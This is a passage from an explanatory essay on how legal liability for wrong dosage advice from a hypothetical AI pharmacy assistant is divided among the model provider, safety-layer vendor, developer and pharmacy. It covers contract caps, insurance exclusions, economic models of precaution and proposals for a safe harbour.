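| No caps or indemnities | $200,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
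| Caps only | $380,000 | $120,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Caps, and the developer must indemnify the vendor and the provider | $380,000 | $620,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Caps, and the pharmacy has agreed not to sue the developer's suppliers | $880,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the contracts only cap liability, the pharmacy can recover $120,000 of the developer's $300,000 share and has to absorb the other $180,000. But the pharmacy has no contract with the layer vendor or the model provider, so the caps in their contracts with the developer do not bind it, and it can seek their full shares.

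If the developer has also promised to indemnify its suppliers, they pay the pharmacy $500,000 and claim it back from the developer. The developer also owes the pharmacy $120,000, so it loses $620,000 in total, more than twice its share of the responsibility. Its own cap does not limit the suppliers' claim, because the cap applies only to what the developer owes the pharmacy. If the developer goes bankrupt, the suppliers bear the $500,000 themselves.

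The last row is the worst for the pharmacy because it agreed not to sue the suppliers, which were half responsible. The developer could try to pass on some of the $120,000 it paid, but not through contribution, because it paid less than its own share. It would have to show that a supplier had broken a promise in its contract, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic guarantees that its model's answers are accurate. If it succeeded, it could recover at most $60,000 from the provider and $30,000 from the vendor.

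A cap may also have exceptions. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a developer that could prove one of these might recover more. In a state where each company owes only its own share, the pharmacy would owe the customer $200,000. The customer would have to sue the other companies for the rest, and the caps would not limit those claims either.

### Who can refuse these terms?

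TermScout, a contract analysis company, found that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, while only 33% offer an indemnity for IP claims. Stanford's CodeX centre published the figures in March 2025. Caps are common in ordinary software contracts too, so the 88% figure alone doesn't show that AI companies are abusing their bargaining power. The 33% figure suggests that many smaller vendors offer less protection than the four large companies do.

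Other contracts pass risk on to the software companies' customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause, found in three software agreements, that binds the software firm's customers to Anthropic's terms and repeats Anthropic's warning about accuracy. The software company IPsoft tells customers that it has not tested or verified its AI features' output. Its intellectual property indemnity excludes claims about that output, and its ordinary limits on liability apply.

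Anthropic's indemnity covers its direct customer and that customer's staff and successors, but not businesses further down the supply chain. If the pharmacy bought its assistant on terms like IPsoft's, the developer could therefore have an indemnity against the handbook publisher's claim while the pharmacy had none.

A small developer usually has to accept a provider's standard terms, often by clicking a button. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. OpenAI's main agreement gives customers more security on one point, since OpenAI can't materially reduce the output indemnity without their written consent. Larger customers can often negotiate, so the published terms may be only a starting point for them.

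A pharmacy that is a national chain could be many times larger than its developer and refuse to accept a cap on the developer's liability. The developer would then owe the chain its full $300,000 share, and perhaps another $500,000 under its indemnities to the suppliers. Its own claims against the suppliers would still be capped at $90,000 in total. Because it contracts with both sides, the developer can bear most of the loss even though it is the company least able to pay.

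### What insurers cover

Insurance can pay for a loss that the contracts leave with one company. A business's general liability policy normally covers injuries to customers and some claims for defamation, and many policies do not mention AI. In January 2026, however, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording, made optional exclusions available to American insurers. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation arising from generative AI. A narrower one keeps the cover for injuries but removes the part of the policy that includes defamation.

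Two pharmacies with the same assistant may therefore have very different insurance cover. Under the broad exclusion, the pharmacy in the last row of the table would have to pay the $880,000 itself. Under the narrow exclusion, its insurer could still pay for the liver damage, but not for Ellen Hale's claim.

The developer and the layer vendor may rely on professional liability insurance, which mainly covers clients' financial losses from faulty work. These policies often exclude bodily injury, while a general liability policy may exclude professional services, so a developer could hold both and still have no cover for the customer's liver damage. The American insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for professional liability and some other policies. It applies to any use, development or deployment of AI and would leave a company that sells only AI products with little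 cover.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had sought permission from American regulators to offer policies that exclude AI-related claims. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Insurers are cautious partly because many customers share the same software. If fifty pharmacies use the same faulty overdose rule, an insurer could face claims from all of them at once, whereas a pharmacist's mistake usually affects only one shop.

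Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that covers legal claims over errors by AI tools such as chatbots. It pays only if the tool performs worse than Armilla expected from its initial assessment, for example if accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The policy might therefore not cover a wrong dose from an AI pharmacy assistant that has always got 2% of its doses wrong.

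A new model version or a stricter filter could change that error rate, so a pharmacy with such a policy should ask whether it has to report updates. If the pharmacy relies on the developer's indemnity instead, it should ask to see the developer's insurance policy, including the exclusions. A certificate that only confirms the developer has liability insurance would not show whether the policy covers AI.

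## Which division of liability would prevent the most harm?

Contracts often leave a loss with the company with the least bargaining power, which may not be the one that could have prevented the injury. Economists ask how a liability rule changes what companies do before anyone gets hurt. They favour rules that give every company a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

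### The economic test

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party able to avoid an accident at the lowest cost, the "cheapest cost avoider", should usually pay for it. That party will then compare the cost of prevention with the cost of accidents. Under the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge, a court makes this comparison itself, and a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) preferred strict liability for whichever party can best compare the costs and act on the result.

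*Liability for accidents*, the economist Steven Shavell's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), gives the total cost to society as x + p(x)h, where x is what a company spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident causes. A company that pays for every accident faces the same total, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. This works when only one company can reduce the risk, but several companies can reduce the risk from the pharmacy assistant.

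Suppose, using invented figures, that one serious injury would cost $100,000. The model provider can spend $2,000 a year on reducing wrong doses, and the layer vendor can spend $1,000 on testing its overdose rule.

| Who takes care | Chance of an injury in a year | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Provider only | 6% | $6,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
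| Vendor only | 5% | $5,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |
| Both | 2% | $2,000 | $3,000 | $5,000 |

Both companies should take care, because that gives the lowest total cost. If only the vendor is strictly liable, it will take care, since this cuts its costs from $10,000 to $6,000. But the provider pays for no injuries, so it has no reason to spend money preventing them.

Splitting strict liability equally has the same result. Once the vendor is careful, the provider could spend $2,000 on care and reduce the expected harm from $5,000 to $2,000. It would save only half of that $3,000 reduction, or $1,500, so it would lose $500 by taking care.

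Giving the provider 70% of the liability and the vendor 30% would persuade both to take precautions, because the provider needs more than two-thirds before its precautions pay for themselves and the vendor needs more than a quarter. But a court would have to know both companies' costs to find this narrow range, and a workable split may not exist. If the provider's precautions cost $2,500, it would need more than five-sixths of the liability, which would leave the vendor with too little. Both companies should still take care in that case, since the total cost would be $5,500.

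A negligence rule does better. Suppose a company pays only if it was careless, and pays the full $100,000 if it was the only careless one. If the vendor is careful, the provider can spend $2,000 on care or accept a 5% chance of paying $100,000, which costs $5,000 on average. If the provider is careful, the vendor can spend $1,000 on care or accept an average cost of $6,000. Both will take care. They would do so even if each paid only for the extra injuries its carelessness caused, which would cost the provider $3,000 on average and the vendor $4,000.

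Even when both companies are careful, there is a 2% chance of an injury, and under this rule the customer bears the loss because neither company has to pay. One solution is to make the pharmacy pay when no supplier was careless. The suppliers would still have the same reasons to take care, and the injured customer would receive compensation.

Holding the pharmacy liable is sensible because it decides how much the assistant does. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* explains that drivers who must pay for every accident consider both how carefully and how often they drive. A pharmacy that must pay for every injury would similarly consider whether the assistant should answer dosage questions at all, or send customers with liver disease to a pharmacist.

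### What the example assumes

Above all, the example assumes that courts can tell whether a company took care. If the vendor is careful but courts recognise the provider's carelessness less than 40% of the time, the provider saves money by being careless. If the provider is careful, the vendor saves money by being careless only when courts recognise it less than about 17% of the time, because the vendor's precautions are cheaper. Claims that injured customers never bring have the same effect as claims that courts wrongly reject. The provider is therefore more likely than the vendor to stop taking care, and its training methods are also hard for outsiders to examine.

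Rizzo, in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, goes further and regards efficiency as an impossible goal for liability law, because courts have no objective measure of social cost. Rizzo thinks strict liability at least provides certainty, since courts don't have to work out who could have avoided the accident at lower cost. The lack of an objective measure is a good reason to distrust precise figures like those in the table, but a court doesn't need them to see that running a few hundred dosage questions costs less than a damaged liver. Strict liability also requires someone to choose which company will be liable, and choosing only one gives the others no reason to take care.

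The companies must also be able to pay. A vendor with only $15,000 to lose would skip $1,000 of testing if it faced a 6% chance of losing that money, because its expected loss would be only $900. Joint and several liability partly solves this problem because, as *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains, it makes one defendant the insurer of another. A developer that might have to pay the vendor's share would have a reason to check the vendor's insurance before buying its layer. But the rule can also make a rich company pay for a poor one's mistakes. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 2000) concludes that neither joint nor separate liability is always better at preventing harm, because the result depends on how much each defendant can pay.

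Sometimes nobody can tell which company caused an injury. In the earlier replay example, the layer had made at least 45 of every 65 harmful answers harmful. If no drafts survived and courts always blamed the more likely cause, the vendor would pay for all 65, and the provider would have no reason to correct its own errors. Shavell, in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*, concludes that liability in proportion to the probability of causation produces better behaviour than any other rule. If 45 is used as the estimate, the vendor would pay about 69% of each claim and the provider 31%. With stored drafts, courts could avoid much of this guesswork.

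The but-for test can also weaken incentives to take care. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (2021) warns that the test can produce counterintuitive results under a negligence rule when several parties contribute to a harm. The earlier example has this problem. Either company's error was enough to cause the harm, so each could argue that its own care would have made no difference.

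The example also leaves out bargaining. A developer strictly liable for every injury could, in theory, pay both suppliers to take care, which would cost $3,000 and reduce its expected liability by $8,000. In practice, a small developer has too little bargaining power to buy extra care, and it would struggle to check whether the suppliers had provided it.

### Testing the proposals on the five cases

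A good rule should place liability on the companies that could have prevented the injury cheaply. The table lists some likely precautions for each version of the pharmacy case.

| Case | Cheap precaution | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The layer misreads a correct draft | Test the overdose rule on correct dosage answers | Layer vendor, application developer |
| B. A wrong draft passes unchanged | Reduce the model's dosage errors, or compare doses with an approved list | Model provider, layer vendor |
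| C. The layer replaces a wrong dose with a new error | Let the layer write doses only from an approved source | Layer vendor, application developer |
| D. Model and layer are each sound, but the edited text misleads | Run dosage questions through the whole assistant | Application developer |
| E. The layer was off | Reduce the model's dosage errors, or send an alert when the layer is off | Model provider, application developer |

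The simplest proposal is to make whoever controls the layer liable. This works well in cases A, C and D, where an edit or the choice of a rule caused the injury. A court would have to divide control between the vendor that built the detector and the developer that configured it, but those are the right two firms to hold liable. In cases B and E, however, the model wrote the wrong dose and its provider would pay nothing. Making the vendor alone strictly liable has the same problem.

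Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains why an upstream company may need to be held responsible for other companies' additions. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that a turbine manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others had added. Sharkey reads the decision as treating the manufacturer as the cheapest cost avoider, because it was often in a better position to warn about the combined product. The argument is weaker for a model provider because a model can work without a safety layer, which also weakens the case for liability under New York's asbestos rule.

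*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) proposes a liability matrix based on whether a system keeps changing after its release, and whether a problem with its data comes from the behaviour of the people who provide and use it or arises independently of them. For a car park's number-plate reader, which rarely changes, the developer would be liable for problems caused by a new plate design, and the operator for those caused by a driver with a fake plate. For a chatbot, which keeps changing, the model's developer would be liable for gaps in the data. The developer and the product's deployer would be jointly liable for problems that people cause, such as by feeding the system biased data.

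Joint liability would make the provider liable in cases B and E, which liability based on control of the layer would not. But the matrix classifies data problems, not the edits that caused the injuries in cases A, C and D, and it has no separate place for a layer vendor. If a court applied joint liability to case A anyway, the pharmacy and the provider would be liable, even though the provider's draft was correct. The companies that could have fixed the rule would be affected only if those two recovered money from them.

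Kretschmer and colleagues also propose a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly. Developers could not pass this duty down the chain by contract. This part of the proposal fits safety layers better. The last company to deal with the user may be unable to fix the fault, and retraining a model after every complaint is impractical, so the companies have to cooperate. If the ban on passing down responsibility also covered damages, a provider could no longer use an indemnity to recover its whole share from a small developer.

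Kretschmer and colleagues would let developers escape liability only if they disclosed enough about their inputs, such as their training data. That disclosure would help a pharmacy less than knowing how often the model gets doses wrong. The group also acknowledges that placing too much liability on developers favours large firms and may slow work on new uses.

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would allocate duties according to four principles:

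- **Control:** who decides how the system works or how people use it
- **Foreseeability:** who can reasonably anticipate the harm
- **Benefit:** who profits from the system
- **Capability:** who has the skill, money and technical access to reduce the risk

These principles can give a sensible answer in every case. In case B, the provider controls the model and has the skill to improve it, while a vendor that sells a dose checker can foresee wrong doses. In case D, control and capability support holding the developer liable, because it can test the whole assistant. In case E, they support holding the developer liable for the missing alert and the provider liable for the wrong dose.

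Benefit is less useful for deciding who should have prevented an injury, because a company can profit from a product without being able to make it safer. It is a better basis for deciding who should bear the remaining loss, since the company that earns money from each additional answer also influences how many answers the assistant gives. Teichmann mainly discusses duties under the AI Act but expects control and foreseeability to influence courts in injury claims too. Like the five factors proposed for AI value chains, the principles have no fixed weights.

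*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) proposes starting with duties on upstream providers. Providers would have to consider how others might modify their models, identify the modifications likely to create unacceptable risks, and add safeguards where feasible. There are few such providers, and they generally have the resources to do this. By contrast, the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023.

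Upstream duties would help in cases B and E if they also covered ordinary dosage errors. They would do little in cases A, C and D, because no provider can test its model with every customer's layer. Williams and colleagues also warn that providers might respond by prohibiting all modifications. A provider that feared claims over edited answers might forbid useful safety layers along with harmful ones.

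They also consider regulating downstream developers directly. Under their narrow version, a developer would have duties only if it modified a regulated model and either knowingly weakened the model's safeguards or had other reasons to think it had created an unacceptable risk. The pharmacy's developer would probably fall outside this rule, since it added a safeguard and had no reason to expect such a risk. A broader duty to test every medical assistant as a whole would help in cases A, C and D. In case E, the developer would also need a duty to check that the layer was still running. None of these duties would give the provider in case B a reason to improve its model, and the cost of meeting them could drive small developers out of the market.

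### When rules downstream make upstream firms do less

Regulating only downstream companies may even reduce safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general-purpose developer and an application developer that builds on its work. The general-purpose developer moves first. Each firm pays for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of its contribution. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product.

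In the simplest version, with revenue split equally and no regulation, each firm contributes 0.25 and the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Suppose a regulator then requires the application developer alone to reach at least 0.49. The general-purpose developer can now contribute nothing, because the application developer will make up the difference to comply. The product's safety level falls slightly, to 0.49. The general-purpose developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, while the application developer's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

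The loss of safety in this example is tiny, but it can be larger when the general-purpose developer takes a bigger share of the revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with these costs, some requirement just below the unregulated level always reduces safety if it applies only downstream, unless one firm takes all the revenue. A requirement at or above that level cannot reduce safety in this way.

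Safety requirements for both firms can improve the result. If the general-purpose developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. Without a legal requirement, the firms could not rely on a promise to do this, because the application developer would gain by contributing less once the other firm had done its part.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares a rule that binds only downstream developers to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while their suppliers have no duties. Laufer also cautions that the model does not measure the effects of any existing law or show whether governments should use liability, audits or taxes. Companies in the model lose revenue if their product is less safe, but a pharmacy customer may not notice that an answer omits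 the dose limit for people with liver disease. The result is therefore a warning about incentives more than a prediction about liability law. It applies most directly to case B, where a provider might do less to prevent wrong doses if the law made every medical developer install a dose checker.

### Does liability discourage safety layers?

Adding a safety layer introduces a new source of error. Per 1,000 answers, the layer in the earlier example corrected 60 wrong answers but made 45 right ones wrong, cutting the number of wrong answers from 100 to 85. Suppose a worse layer also corrects 60 but makes 90 right ones wrong, leaving 130 wrong. If every wrong answer does the same harm, the developer's decision whether to add a layer depends on which errors it has to pay for.

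| The developer pays for | Without a layer | With the better layer | With the poorer layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the errors that the layer adds | 0 | 45 | 90 |
| Only the errors that the model made | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Every wrong answer that customers receive | 100 | 85 | 130 |

Under the first rule, the developer does best without a layer, even though the better one would protect customers. This illustrates the worry that liability discourages safety measures. The second rule gives the developer immunity for the layer's errors, so the developer will want a layer but won't care which one, and may buy the poorer one if it is cheaper. Courts could create a similar effect by extending Section 230's protection for filters to layers that delete text. Only the third rule leads the developer to choose the better layer and reject the poorer one.

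The vendor's position is harder, because it may have to pay for the 45 errors its layer adds without getting credit for the 60 it corrects. It can stay in business if the developer is liable for the model's errors. The developer would then be willing to pay up to the value of 60 avoided errors for the layer, which is more than the vendor's expected liability for 45. The vendor of the poorer layer would have to cover 90 errors and would find no buyer. But if nobody were liable for the model's errors, even the better layer would save the developer nothing. Liability for a layer's mistakes is therefore most likely to discourage useful layers when nobody is liable for the mistakes those layers would have corrected.

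Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability would hold back the use of AI agents if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They propose a system for registering and controlling agents, so they have an interest in presenting the existing arrangements as inadequate. But some insurers exclude AI claims, and a single large claim might force a small vendor without cover out of the market, even if its safety layer prevents more harm than it causes.

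Immunity also limits what people learn about a product's dangers. Sharkey compares AI to medicines, whose risks often become clear only after many people have used them. Lawsuits reveal unknown dangers and give manufacturers a reason to keep monitoring their products. A vendor that could never be liable when its safety layer deletes a dose limit from an answer would have less reason to count how often that happens.

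No study appears to have measured how liability affects the number or quality of safety layers on sale. Based on the arguments so far, full immunity looks harder to justify than liability that gives careful companies some protection.

### What a safe harbour would require

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions that the law sets in advance. Kretschmer and colleagues cite American copyright law, which protects online services that respond promptly to requests to remove infringing material. A safe harbour for safety layers should also require testing, because a response to a complaint would come too late for the first customer with liver damage.

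Williams and colleagues offer a starting point, although they are describing regulatory duties and not a defence to injury claims. The developers covered by their proposal would register with an authority and explain what they had changed and how they intended to use the model. They would also have to show that the change did not create an unacceptable risk, or that they had reduced the risk enough. For a layer in a pharmacy assistant, a safe harbour could require the company to:

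- measure how many wrong doses the layer misses and how many correct answers it spoils, using the whole assistant and conversations of several messages
- repeat the tests after any change to the model, the layer or its settings
- keep drafts, the layer's results and version numbers long enough for an injured customer to use them, with protection for health data
- tell buyers the error rates and known limits, such as an inability to remember earlier messages
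- monitor the layer after release, and correct reported faults within a fixed time

Testing before release would not be enough. If a layer spoils one dosage answer in 1,000, a test of 500 answers has about a 61% chance of finding no fault. Sharkey similarly argues that AI developers who test their models before release and document their work still can't ignore risks that appear later.

The safe harbour should protect suppliers from negligence claims but leave the pharmacy liable to its customer. It would then work much like the negligence rule in the example, except that companies would know the standard in advance and courts would have records to check. In case A, a vendor that had met the conditions would owe nothing, and the pharmacy would bear the loss. The safe harbour would not protect a developer that had never tested the whole assistant, as in case D, or one that had failed to notice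 that the layer was off, as in case E.

A low standard could do more harm than no safe harbour. If a vendor could qualify by completing a $300 checklist that hardly reduced the risk, it would have no financial reason to spend $1,000 on proper tests. An independent tester should therefore choose some of the questions and keep them secret, so that vendors can't adjust their layers to pass a known test. The model provider should also have to meet conditions, such as measuring dosage errors and announcing updates. Otherwise the safe harbour would set a standard only for downstream companies, which carries the risk that Laufer and colleagues describe.

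A safe harbour of this kind would be easier to introduce in the United States than in the EU. A state legislature could change its own rules on negligence and product liability. EU countries generally cannot add defences to the Product Liability Directive, so a careful vendor could still be liable there if its layer was defective.
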